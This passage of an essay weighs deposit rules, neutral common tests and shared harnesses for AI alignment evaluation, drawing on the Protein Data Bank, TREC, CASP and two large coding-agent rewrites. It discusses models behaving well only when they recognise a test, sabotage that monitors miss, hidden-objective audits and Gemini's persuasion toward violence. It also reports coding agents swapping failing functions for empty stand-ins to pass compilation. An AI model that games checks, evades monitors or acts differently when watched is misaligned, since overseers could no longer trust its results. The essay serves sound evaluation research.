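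The format accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a companion project that displays the records, reports that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Some of those settings may be in paper appendices that the collection's software never read, but a reader of the record wouldn't know them.

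Jan Batzner told IBM Research, in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift". The history of structural biology suggests that this can take a long time. The Protein Data Bank's first format copied the layout of an 80-column punched card and couldn't hold very large molecules in one file. A better format appeared in 1996, but crystallographers resisted it because hundreds of programs used the old one. Software developers agreed to switch in 2011, but the archive didn't require the new format for X-ray structures until 2019.

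### Adoption and money

The format's most important user so far is apparently the US government's CAISI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that CAISI has adopted the format, but doesn't specify whether CAISI stores its own results this way or expects others to. Either practice would help, though it wouldn't be a deposit rule. CAISI's draft guidance on running benchmarks, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is voluntary.

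The $63,000 that Founders Pledge gave the coalition pays for Evaluation Cards, the public display, rather than for people to check records. The grant is less than 1% of what the US centre of the Protein Data Bank spends in a year.

The economic case for archiving evaluation results is also weaker than the case for archiving protein structures. Batzner and colleagues estimated that rerunning everything in their collection would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the model's price. Even the highest figure is only $1.60 per result, compared with $100,000 for a protein structure. The estimate leaves out tests of AI agents, which are much more expensive. The collection lists single runs of one agent test that cost between $68 and $412. Still, saving a few hundred dollars is a minor reason to deposit a result. The stronger reasons are that others can check it, and that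 nobody can reproduce it after the company withdraws the model.

### A deposit rule for one paper

Suppose a university group reports that a coding agent sabotaged its assigned task in 60 of 500 trials, or 12%. The group ran the trials in Inspect and used a second language model to judge the transcripts. A conference with a deposit rule could ask the group for the following:

| Item | What the group submits | Who can see it |
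|---|---|---|
| Result | The score, its margin of error and the definition of sabotage | Everyone |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the trials | Everyone |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits and the tools the agent could use | Everyone |
| Code | The test, with the versions of Inspect and other packages | Everyone |
| Judge | The judging model and its full instructions | Everyone |
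| Transcripts | All 500, each with its score | Everyone, apart from dangerous passages |
| Reserve tasks | Tasks kept secret so that models can't train on them | Approved testers, until a fixed date |

Inspect already logs most of this, and the converter would turn it into a record. The archive's software would reject any record with an empty field. If the group can't know something, such as a setting that the model's provider keeps secret, it would have to state in the field that the value is unknown. This is stricter than the coalition's current rule, which lets contributors omit the temperature.

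A curator would then recalculate the 12% from the individual scores and read 50 random transcripts to check whether the judge scored them correctly. If the judge was wrong in 10% of trials, the chance of finding no errors in the 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it was wrong in 2%, the chance is about 36%, so a check of this size would probably catch frequent errors but could miss occasional ones. The curator wouldn't need to run the agent again.

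After the check, the archive would issue an entry number. The conference would publish the paper only if it included that number, as Baker and Saenger recommended for proteins. The conference's reviewers could also read the curator's report.

Some material would have to stay restricted. If the agent wrote working attack code in 20 of the trials, those transcripts could go to a body with secure storage, such as UK AISI or CAISI. The public record would still list the 20 scores and a hash of each transcript. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anybody edits the text. An approved researcher could later use the hashes to confirm that the stored transcripts were the ones behind the paper. The coalition's format already has a hash field and a category for private datasets. NIST and the nonprofit OpenMined are also developing methods for testing AI when the data or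 models can't be shared, according to ExecutiveGov.

Reserve tasks need an expiry date, because otherwise authors could call everything a reserve task and deposit nothing. The 1989 crystallography policy allowed delays but capped them, and the union shortened the caps once people had got used to depositing.

If each paper took a curator half a day, 1,000 papers a year would take 500 working days, or a little over two full-time curators. At $150,000 each, they would cost roughly $340,000 a year, more than five times the Founders Pledge grant. Without that money, the archive would still receive deposits, but no curator would review them.

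### Who could refuse a company's blog post?

Crystallographers had to publish in a limited number of journals, so an editor could hold up their careers by requiring an entry number. Alignment researchers at universities depend on the big machine learning conferences in a similar way. But a company that announces test results in a blog post or the report accompanying a new model doesn't need an editor's approval.

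Companies also leave out the most. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and test for which both the developer and an outside group had reported results. On average, the outside groups supplied only 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none. A rule that conferences enforced would therefore improve the outside groups' records, which are already more complete.

The problem is less severe for safety tests. Developers were the only source for just 0.8% of the safety results in the collection, compared with 15.1% of the results for tests of AI agents. Most of the public safety results have an outside source that a conference or funder might influence. But the collection includes only published results, and a company's most worrying findings may come from tests it never mentions.

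Funders are probably the best place to start. As with the Human Genome Project, a small number of donors and government institutes pay for much of the alignment work done outside companies. If Coefficient Giving and UK AISI required a deposit from every project they fund, as NIH required of its sequencing centres, they would cover many independent evaluators without needing a conference committee to agree. The same grants could pay for the curators. If curation costs the 1–2% of research spending that wwPDB considers normal, $340,000 would cover about $17 million to $34 million of research a year.

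Applying deposit rules to companies would take a law or a contract. Founders Pledge expected the EU's AI Office to gain binding powers over the most advanced models in August 2026, and a regulator can demand records that a journal can't. Government institutes that test models before release could also write permission to deposit the scores into their agreements with companies. But the institutes would have little leverage in Britain and the United States, where companies take part voluntarily and could withdraw.

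Hugging Face offers companies a milder incentive to deposit results. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how a deposited result can appear on the model's page, with a link to the full record. A developer whose model's page shows only outsiders' scores may want to add its own. This would work best for open models, since the most capable closed models aren't distributed through Hugging Face.

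## Whether a neutral body should run common tests

Under a deposit rule, researchers submit the results of tests they designed and ran themselves. Some fields have gone further and let one organisation set the test, keep the answers and score everyone's entries. Groups then don't have to build their own tests, and a newcomer's results can be compared with everyone else's. The danger is that a whole field could spend years working on what one organisation thinks matters.

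### How TREC compares search programs

Information retrieval is the study of how to find documents that answer a person's question. According to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), by Rowe, Wood and colleagues, the field's largest widely used test collection around 1990 had about 12,000 documents, and researchers had no standard way to compare their programs. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, asked the standards agency NIST for a collection of about a million documents, which NIST recalls was 100 times larger than any other public collection. Donna Harman, who built it, persuaded DARPA to let everyone use it and suggested a workshop where researchers could compare results. That workshop, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), was first held in 1992, with about 750,000 documents.

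A TREC collection consists of documents, queries, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. The judgements take the most work. At a minute per document, one person working full-time would need about six years to check 750,000 documents against a single query.

TREC avoids this by pooling. Each team runs the queries through its own program and submits a ranked list of documents for each one. Assessors then read only the documents near the top of at least one list. In this invented example, they read the top four from each of three programs:

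| Rank | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D12 | D7 | D12 |
| 2 | D7 | D31 | D40 |
| 3 | D55 | D12 | D7 |
| 4 | D31 | D68 | D90 |

The lists have twelve entries but only seven different documents, so the assessor reads seven. Suppose D7, D12, D31 and D68 turn out to be relevant. Program B found all four, A found three and C found two. A common TREC score, average precision, also rewards a program for putting relevant documents near the top. Program A had relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 4. At each of those ranks, the scorer works out what share of the list so far was relevant, then divides the total by the four known relevant documents:

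(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 ≈ 0.69

A researcher who writes a new program the following year can score it against the same judgements for free. But if it finds a relevant document, D203, that none of the first three programs ranked highly, D203 counts as irrelevant because no assessor has read it. Real pools are deeper, often including the top 100 documents from each list, so this happens less often. Justin Zobel, a computer scientist who checked TREC's results in 1998, concluded that the assessors had probably missed many relevant documents but that the ranking of programs was reliable.

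Assessors also disagree about relevance. Ellen Voorhees of NIST had extra assessors judge the same documents, and any two of them agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either called relevant. Yet replacing one assessor's judgements with another's barely changed the ranking of the programs. TREC could therefore compare programs without settling exactly what "relevant" means.

### What TREC cost and what it returned

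NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's value between 1991 and 2009. In 2009 dollars, Rowe and colleagues estimated that running TREC cost $29.0 million, or about $1.5 million a year, and that taking part cost participants another $1.0 million.

The study estimated the benefits using contingent valuation, a method that asks people directly what something is worth to them. It received 404 replies and used the 93 from the United States. Of those, 28 came from companies that accounted for 58% of American firms' spending on retrieval research in 2008, and 61 from universities and academic laboratories.

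The reported benefits came to $105 million, or $153 million when scaled up to cover organisations that hadn't replied. Rowe and colleagues then discounted all the figures by 7% a year, so that a dollar in 2009 counted for less than a dollar in 1991. This gave benefits of $53.3 million, or $80.7 million scaled up, against costs of $15.9 million. Each dollar spent therefore returned $3.35 on the lower estimate and $5.07 on the higher one, figures that NIST repeats in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*.

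Those ratios look more exact than they are. The people who estimated TREC's value had mostly received its benefits free. More than 95% had used its test collections, and 83% had attended a workshop. NIST had reasonably argued beforehand that retrieval researchers were best able to judge TREC's effects, but those researchers had an interest in its survival. They also had to imagine almost two decades of research without it, in which somebody else might eventually have built a large collection.

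The ratios also leave out the benefit to the public. Respondents guessed that TREC had produced 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which would have saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues sensibly left this guess out. Even on the lower estimate, TREC would have lost money only if respondents had exaggerated more than threefold, so it probably paid for itself.

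Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving retrieval research but told RTI that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s. By then, search companies were working with far larger collections than TREC's. A public test of AI models could lose influence in the same way if companies' private tests become much more demanding.

### CASP's blind predictions

AlphaFold beat its rivals in 2020 at the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP). The contest has run every two years since 1994, according to the University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions*. CASP needs no pooling because its answers come from experiments. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose shapes they have recently worked out but have not yet published or placed in the Protein Data Bank. The organisers release each protein's sequence, and teams submit predicted shapes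 before the answer becomes public.

The main score compares the predicted position of one carbon atom in each of the protein's building blocks with its measured position:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its atoms inside the four limits scores 70. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

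Independent scientists assess the predictions without knowing which team made them. CASP co-founder Krzysztof Fidelis told NIGMS, the NIH institute that funded the contest, that its impact was "essentially bringing rigor into the field". Before CASP, a researcher could adjust a method until it reproduced a known structure and then report success. CASP's entrants can't do that because they don't have the structure.

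### A Nobel Prize and an expired grant

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised work that had been tested in CASP, the structure prediction contest. NIH gave the contest's centre at the University of California, Davis, $638,990 in fiscal year 2024, and the grant period ended on 31 May 2025, according to AI Analytics' *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a copy of the grant record. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), the organisers' paper on the 2024 contest, credits only that grant.

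*Science* reported in 2025 that the NIH money was running out and that Google DeepMind had provided temporary funding. The next contest went ahead in 2026, and the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *17th Community Wide Experiment* lists 186 groups and 25,945 predictions. The centre's website still names NIH as its sponsor, but that may be left over from the old grant, so it is unclear who paid for the 2026 contest.

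DeepMind, the contest's best-known winner, was now funding it. Secret answers and outside assessors limit what any donor could influence, and there is no sign that DeepMind tried to influence the results. But such funding would be a bigger problem for an alignment contest, because its results could affect whether a company was allowed to release a product.

CASP was cheap, popular and scientifically important, but it still lost its main funding. TREC was more secure because NIST ran it. Voorhees points out in *TREC* that NIST is one of only two US federal laboratories with its own legal authorisation and annual budget from Congress. NIST's budget and other income came to about $1 billion in 2010, and TREC's average cost was roughly 0.15% of that. A programme that small can survive inside a large agency without winning a new grant every few years.

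### How a common test can mislead

Once everyone uses the same test, developers have a reason to raise their scores by any means available, and some of the apparent progress can come from luck alone. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, all of which would get 60% right in the long run, and tries each on a public test with 500 questions. Chance moves a typical score by about 2.2 percentage points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 64% on average. A company that announces only that score will appear to have made progress, although the version that earned it is no better than the others.

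A real improvement can also be narrower than it looks. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's rate of compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. This is a good result for the topics tested, but someone would need to test Gemini on topics Google had never seen to find out whether it had become less manipulative in general.

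Adopting a standard test too early can also keep researchers measuring the wrong thing. Jigsaw's Perspective service defined a toxic comment as one "likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that such posts can hold readers' attention as well as drive them away. Researchers also used the toxicity score to study hate speech and political incivility, which are not the same as toxicity. They kept using Perspective partly because earlier papers had used it and they wanted comparable results.

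The organiser also gains power over what people study. Of the 61 academic respondents in RTI's survey, 67% thought TREC had increased the number of students taking graduate degrees in retrieval. That is welcome if TREC chose good problems. But a student who preferred a problem outside the test would have had fewer comparable results to cite and perhaps a harder time finding a job.

### Changing the questions

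TREC and CASP partly solve these problems by keeping the answers from entrants until they have submitted their work, so nobody can check 20 versions against the test and submit the one that scores best by luck. That protection ends when the answers become public, so each new contest needs new questions.

TREC and CASP have also dropped tasks that had served their purpose. TREC began adding specialised tasks, called tracks, in 1994, and by 2000 it had retired its original main task, leaving only tracks. It has since covered spam, video and the search for evidence in lawsuits. After AlphaFold's success, CASP ended several categories, including the refinement of rough models, and added RNA structures. In 2026, predictions of single protein shapes, once the contest's main focus, made up only 13% of submissions, compared with 38% for RNA and 41% for assemblies of several molecules.

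Changing the task makes it harder to measure progress over time. Chris Buckley and two colleagues dealt with this by running successive versions of search programs on TREC's original 1992 collection. Most programs had improved significantly by 1997. An organiser could similarly keep one old test for occasional comparisons while changing the task in the main contest.

The organiser's power is harder to limit, but it can be shared. Outside researchers propose and run many of TREC's tracks, and CASP uses independent assessors. Voluntary participation also helps. A laboratory that thinks the organiser has chosen the wrong question can publish its own test, although the test will probably get less attention.

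### Tests that a model has seen or can recognise

In an alignment test, the system being tested may have already read the questions, a problem TREC never had. An outside evaluator who sends questions to a company's servers has to trust the company not to keep them. The company could hand over its model instead, but then it would have to trust the evaluator not to leak a very valuable file.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both risks. Google put a model and the evaluators' questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its contents and can prove which program it is running. The evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model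 as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, tested it with unpublished questions from the nonprofit MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own questions.

The pilot used a small, old model, and the enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so evaluators still had to trust Google's hardware and security design. But the method could let a neutral body reuse secret questions across companies without giving any of them an advantage.

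Secrecy doesn't stop a model from working out that it is being tested, which Anthropic's Petri team has tried to make less common. A common test may even make this worse. If one organisation writes all the scenarios, models could learn its style from published examples. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate b when it doesn't. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then

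measured rate = (1 − r) × b

A model that misbehaves in 5% of the situations it thinks are real, but never when it recognises a test, will misbehave in 3.5% of trials if it recognises 30% of them. If the next model recognises 80% but is otherwise the same, the figure falls to 1%. A yearly contest would show a large improvement, although the new model is just as likely to misbehave when it thinks a situation is real. The organiser can't simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Scenarios from several independent authors would help, as would records of real use with personal details removed.

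### Which alignment tests are ready

Cyril Cleverdon had begun testing retrieval systems at Cranfield in England in the 1950s, so TREC enlarged a method that researchers had argued over for more than 30 years. Alignment researchers have no method as settled for measuring traits such as honesty or deception. To find out whether a trait is ready for a common test, they could run several rival tests of it on the same ten models. If the tests rank the models in much the same order, a neutral body could reasonably choose one. If they don't, making one official would hide a disagreement that researchers still need to resolve.

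Some narrower tasks do have a known answer. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. A neutral body could train a new set of such models every year, keep their objectives secret, and let teams compete to find them with different interpretability tools. The design would be close to CASP's, and the results would give donors some evidence about which tools are worth maintaining. However, a flaw trained into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

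Pooling could also reduce the work of testing monitors, the programs that search an AI agent's transcripts for signs of sabotage. Suppose an organiser has 100,000 transcripts, and five monitors each flag the 200 they rank as most suspicious. Experts then read at most 1,000 transcripts, and anyone who later builds a monitor can reuse their judgements. Any sabotage that all five monitors missed would be counted as harmless, which is a more serious error than overlooking a document in a library search. Experts could look for missed cases by reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts, but this is only a rough check. If they read 300 and found no sabotage, the true rate could still be about 1%, or nearly 1,000 missed cases.

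Independent expertise is harder to find than in CASP, where the answers come from laboratories with no stake in which program wins. AI companies know their own models best and have built some of the best tests. A neutral body would need their advice on what can go wrong and could accept task suggestions from their staff. But people outside the companies would have to choose the final tasks, keep them secret and score the results.

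### Who could play NIST's part

NIST has started something similar to TREC for AI in general. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models on hidden data and publishes the scores, and anyone who accepts its rules can take part. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos as the first subjects. None of them concerns alignment, but outside groups can supply data for new tests. According to the road map NIST (2026) published in July, the programme is still in its initial phase and will accept very few new tests during it.

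The American centre that tests AI models for dangerous abilities also belongs to NIST, but its position is much weaker. Formerly CAISI, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The report also says that CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. According to two anonymous former officials, it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI has since invited comments on a draft guide, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it hasn't stopped publishing altogether. But a common test depends on regularly publishing results, including embarrassing ones.

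A US House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorisation would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

UK AISI has more money and staff, and its harness is already the closest thing to a common standard. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million, without saying over how many years. Founders Pledge had feared a worse outcome earlier in the year, when it warned that political support for the institute had weakened.

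AISI's legal position is less secure. It is a research organisation inside a government department, so ministers could reorganise or close it. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records that a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. The government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. AISI therefore depends on companies' cooperation. The *Financial Times* has reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to the investment platform AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

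The EU's AI Office was due to gain the power to compel companies in August, but it lacks testing capacity. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 for work on manipulation tests that the office needs. A regulator may also be the wrong host for a contest like TREC, because companies would be less frank in front of an official who could fine them. TREC's host, NIST, has no regulatory powers, and Rowe and colleagues credit TREC with creating a setting where researchers openly discussed their programs' failures.

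The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing institutes, is another candidate to run common tests. In July it issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Running a shared test would be a larger commitment than issuing guidance, but the test could continue if one country withdrew, much as the Protein Data Bank's partner centres protect its archive.

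The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a new organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by firms they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the public institutes also run tests.

The network's members could start with one narrow contest, such as the search for hidden objectives, and let AISI host it. TREC has cost perhaps $2.3 million a year on average at today's prices, which is about 3% of AISI's annual budget and nearly a quarter of CAISSI's. Training new models every year could cost more than TREC's document judging did. The contest would use open models, so the first rounds wouldn't need any company's permission.

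## Whether AI coding agents make shared tools unnecessary

Sharing a harness saves the most work when harnesses are hard to write, and coding agents have made them much easier to write. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs, so it can write code, run it and revise it when it fails. If a laboratory can get a harness fitted exactly to its needs in a day, it has less reason to wait for another group's maintainers or to help pay them.

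The argument also applies to maintenance. When a new version of Anthropic's package broke Inspect's connection to Anthropic's models, someone had to find the cause and publish a fix. A lab with a private harness could have an agent fix such a fault the same morning, without having to keep anyone else's copy working. The free-rider problem would shrink because maintenance would take less work.

Some companies already build software this way. OpenAI describes a codebase that three engineers started from scratch with its Codex agent. Five months later it had about a million lines of code, and the team had accepted roughly 1,500 changes.

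### Two very large rewrites

Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate the whole program into Rust in May 2026.

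Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and revised the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests.

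The second rewrite moved the software that runs Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, from TypeScript to Rust. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the rewrite.

| | Bun | Copilot's software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig before translation | Over 800,000 lines of Rust after it |
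| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of model use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Human work | One engineer, supervising for most of the 11 days | About three weeks of Toub's time, plus colleagues' work |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

These costs come to about 31 cents a line for Bun and 15 cents for Copilot. At those rates, a 20,000-line harness would cost between $3,000 and $6,200. That is about one to two weeks' salary for an engineer paid $150,000 a year, so a private harness is affordable.

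Both accounts come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and Microsoft sells Copilot. But the new Bun is in everyday use, because Anthropic's coding program has run on it since June.

People also did more of the work than the headlines suggested. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and connected it to other programs. Sumner repeatedly had to change the agents' instructions. When told to make the code compile, the agents had replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner then had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

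The Rust version of Bun passed all the tests but had 19 known faults that the Zig version didn't, which the team has since fixed. One fault occurred because a necessary step was inside a check. Zig always ran the check, but Rust ran it only in developers' test versions, so the finished product skipped the step.

### What a new test lacks

Translating a program into another programming language suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. On Linux, Bun's tests make nearly 1.4 million checks. Developers of the Ladybird browser had a similar advantage when they moved part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. They required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and finished about 25,000 lines in two weeks, according to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

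Coding agents can check some alignment tooling against an existing implementation. For example, an agent that writes a TransformerLens adapter for a new model can run the original and adapted versions on the same text and compare their activations. If the activations match on a wide range of texts, the adapter is probably right.

A new test for deception has no such reference. If an agent writes a scorer that misses half the lies, the program still runs normally and returns a plausible number. Someone has to read transcripts and decide what should have counted as a lie. Bun's tests would probably have caught any of the empty stand-ins that had stayed in the code, but nothing would expose a similar shortcut in a scorer unless someone had already written down the correct scores.

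A laboratory could have its agent copy Inspect and compare the two programs' results. That would work well only as long as somebody kept Inspect correct.

### One set of replies, two scores

Suppose two laboratories each have an agent write a harness for the same 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. Harness 1 takes the last option letter in a reply as the answer, and Harness 2 takes the first. Both work on short replies, which may be the only kind anyone tested.

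| Model's reply | Correct option | Harness 1 reads | Harness 2 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C" | C | C | C |
| "A common mistake is B, but the answer is C." | C | C | A |

In the second reply, Harness 2 wrongly parses the word "A" as an option. Suppose the model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and 160 of its replies begin with "A" in this way. Harness 1 marks 800 replies correct. Harness 2 marks about 712 correct, made up of 672 of the 840 short replies and the roughly 40 longer ones for which the correct option happens to be A. The same replies therefore score 80% in one laboratory and about 71.2% in the other.

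A second model that always replies with a single letter and gets 76% right would score 76% on both. It would rank below the first model in one laboratory and above it in the other. A gap like this can occur without agents, as the two very different MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B showed, but agents make it easy to have a hundred harnesses instead of three or four.

Sharing also spreads the work of finding such errors. Suppose each group has a 2% chance of noticing a given error within a year. If 100 groups use one harness, the chance that at least one of them notices is

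1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

and a single repair then corrects it for everyone. If each group has a private harness with its own error, only about two of the hundred will find theirs.

Private harnesses do have an advantage. An error in a shared harness affects all 100 groups until someone finds it, whereas disagreements between private harnesses can reveal that something is wrong. This advantage is smaller if the same model wrote most of them, because they may share its mistakes. It also depends on groups comparing results, which takes work that a shared harness mostly avoids.

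Agents can also do some of the checking. The reviewing agents found serious memory errors in Bun before release. But each private harness still needs its own check, and someone has to judge whether its scores mean what the laboratory says they mean.

Outsiders have the hardest task. A regulator who has studied Inspect can apply that knowledge to every result produced with it. With private harnesses, the regulator must obtain and study a different program for each company, perhaps one that no employee has read in full. Danjou, a developer who moved a smaller program to Rust one command at a time, calls accepting a million lines at once "merging hope". GitHub's gradual approach reduces that risk, but an outsider would still have 800,000 lines to examine.

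### More code, the same reviewers

Agents can also help the maintainers of shared tools. Microsoft has published figures for the main codebase of .NET, its free software for building and running programs. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked an agent for 878 changes. They accepted 535, rejected or abandoned 253, and had not decided on the rest.

That is an acceptance rate of 67.9% for the agent's decided changes, compared with 87.1% for changes by Microsoft staff and 79.7% for those by outside contributors. Maintainers later reversed 0.6% of the agent's accepted changes, compared with 0.8% of all others. Staff tended to give the agent smaller, better-defined tasks, so the figures don't compare equal work. The agent's acceptance rate rose from about 42% in the first month to about 71% by early 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

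The agent helped most clearly with the backlog. Of its changes that addressed a recorded bug report or request, 20% addressed one that was more than two years old. One engineer, working from a phone, assigned the agent more than 20 waiting tasks in an hour and reviewed 22 proposed changes by the evening. One repair, in code the engineer didn't know well, took five minutes to review but would have taken hours or a day to find. Another task went through more than 20 revisions before the engineer closed it. The agent was good at well-specified changes but poor at deciding how a large system should fit together.

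According to a summary by daily.dev, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. If each review takes an hour, ten accepted changes need about 15 hours of review when an agent writes them and 11.5 when Microsoft staff do. Microsoft still benefits, because its staff save many more hours of writing than they spend on the extra review. The tradeoff is worse for a project like TransformerLens, where volunteers had already written the code and reviewers were scarce, because agents save contributors time but give maintainers more to review.

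Microsoft's maintainers also chose every task, whereas most free projects receive unsolicited contributions. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, said that about 20% of its security reports in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, and volunteers spent hours examining vulnerabilities that didn't exist. He has also praised reports of real faults that a researcher found using AI tools, so the quality of reports depended heavily on whether the sender had checked the AI's output.

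Some projects have responded with restrictions. Curl stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A ban is hard to enforce and also turns away careful contributors who use agents. Inspect Evals has restricted contributions too, but did not cite agents as a reason.

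### Tailwind's readers disappear

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for designing web pages, and coding agents use it constantly. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, laid off three of its four engineers on 6 January 2026, according to PPC Land. Chief executive Adam Wathan said in a comment reproduced by Willison that Tailwind was more popular than ever but revenue was down nearly 80%. Customers found the company's paid products only through Tailwind's documentation, and visits to those pages had fallen about 40% since early 2023.

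The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* reports that Wathan blamed AI. That is plausible, but the drop in traffic probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since revenue fell twice as far. Agents can also write the kind of ready-made page designs the company sells. Wathan disclosed the layoffs while declining a contributor's proposal to make the documentation easier for AI models to read. The change would have helped users but might have reduced visits further.

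### A model of the whole ecosystem

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if Tailwind's experience becomes widespread. "Vibe coding" means having an agent build software with little or no human coding. In the paper's economic model, a developer invests in building a package before knowing how good it will be, then releases it only if the expected reward justifies documenting and maintaining it. The reward might be money, reputation or a better job. Users choose a package, then use it directly or through an agent.

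Let a be how useful the agent makes a package, relative to using it directly. With one of the paper's preferred settings, the share of use that goes through agents is

v = a³ / (1 + a³)

If the two ways are equally useful, a is 1 and half of use goes through agents. If agents are a third more useful, about 70% of use goes through them.

When v is 70%, agents make new software about 12% cheaper to build, but they also cut developers' rewards by 70%, because Koren and colleagues assume that developers earn rewards only from direct users. A fall in rewards of more than about 11% is enough to reduce the number of developers who build packages. Under the paper's formulas and preferred values, the number of shared packages falls by 70%, their average quality by about 5%, and the benefit to users by about 36%, even though the agents themselves are useful.

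The result depends mostly on the assumption about rewards. If developers use agents but users still come to the developers directly, the model predicts more development and better packages. Some of the numbers are also rough, such as the figure for how readily users switch between packages, which comes from a study of video games.

Alignment tools are partly protected from the effects of coding agents. Koren and colleagues calculate that with 70% of use going through agents, the number of packages could stay the same if at least 84% of developers' rewards didn't depend on how people used the packages. UK AISI funds Inspect with public money, and TransformerLens has relied on grants, so neither depends on sales to people who read its documentation. Their maintainers' reputations are less protected, because a researcher whose agent chose a library may not know its name, let alone cite it.

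AI coding agents could also reduce the number of bug reports that maintainers receive. Bug reports from users of Inspect Evals helped guide Inspect's development. If an agent quietly works around a fault, its user gets a result, but the maintainers never hear about the problem, and every other user's agent may have to work around it too.

In the model, everyone still chooses a shared package, whereas this argument began with the possibility that users will have agents write private ones instead. Adding that option would probably make sharing decline more steeply, though users with simple needs might lose little.

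### Where agents leave the shortage

Agents can do much to ease the shortage of programming time. Overdue repairs, adapters for new models and design changes now take much less work, provided that a maintainer can state what a correct result looks like. The redesign of TransformerLens took more than a year, and a similar project might now take weeks. Mitchell Hashimoto, a developer quoted by Willison, said that Bun could now move to almost any programming language in a week or two. This speed also makes it less risky for a field to settle on a shared tool early, because it could correct a poor design for its common harness much more easily than before.

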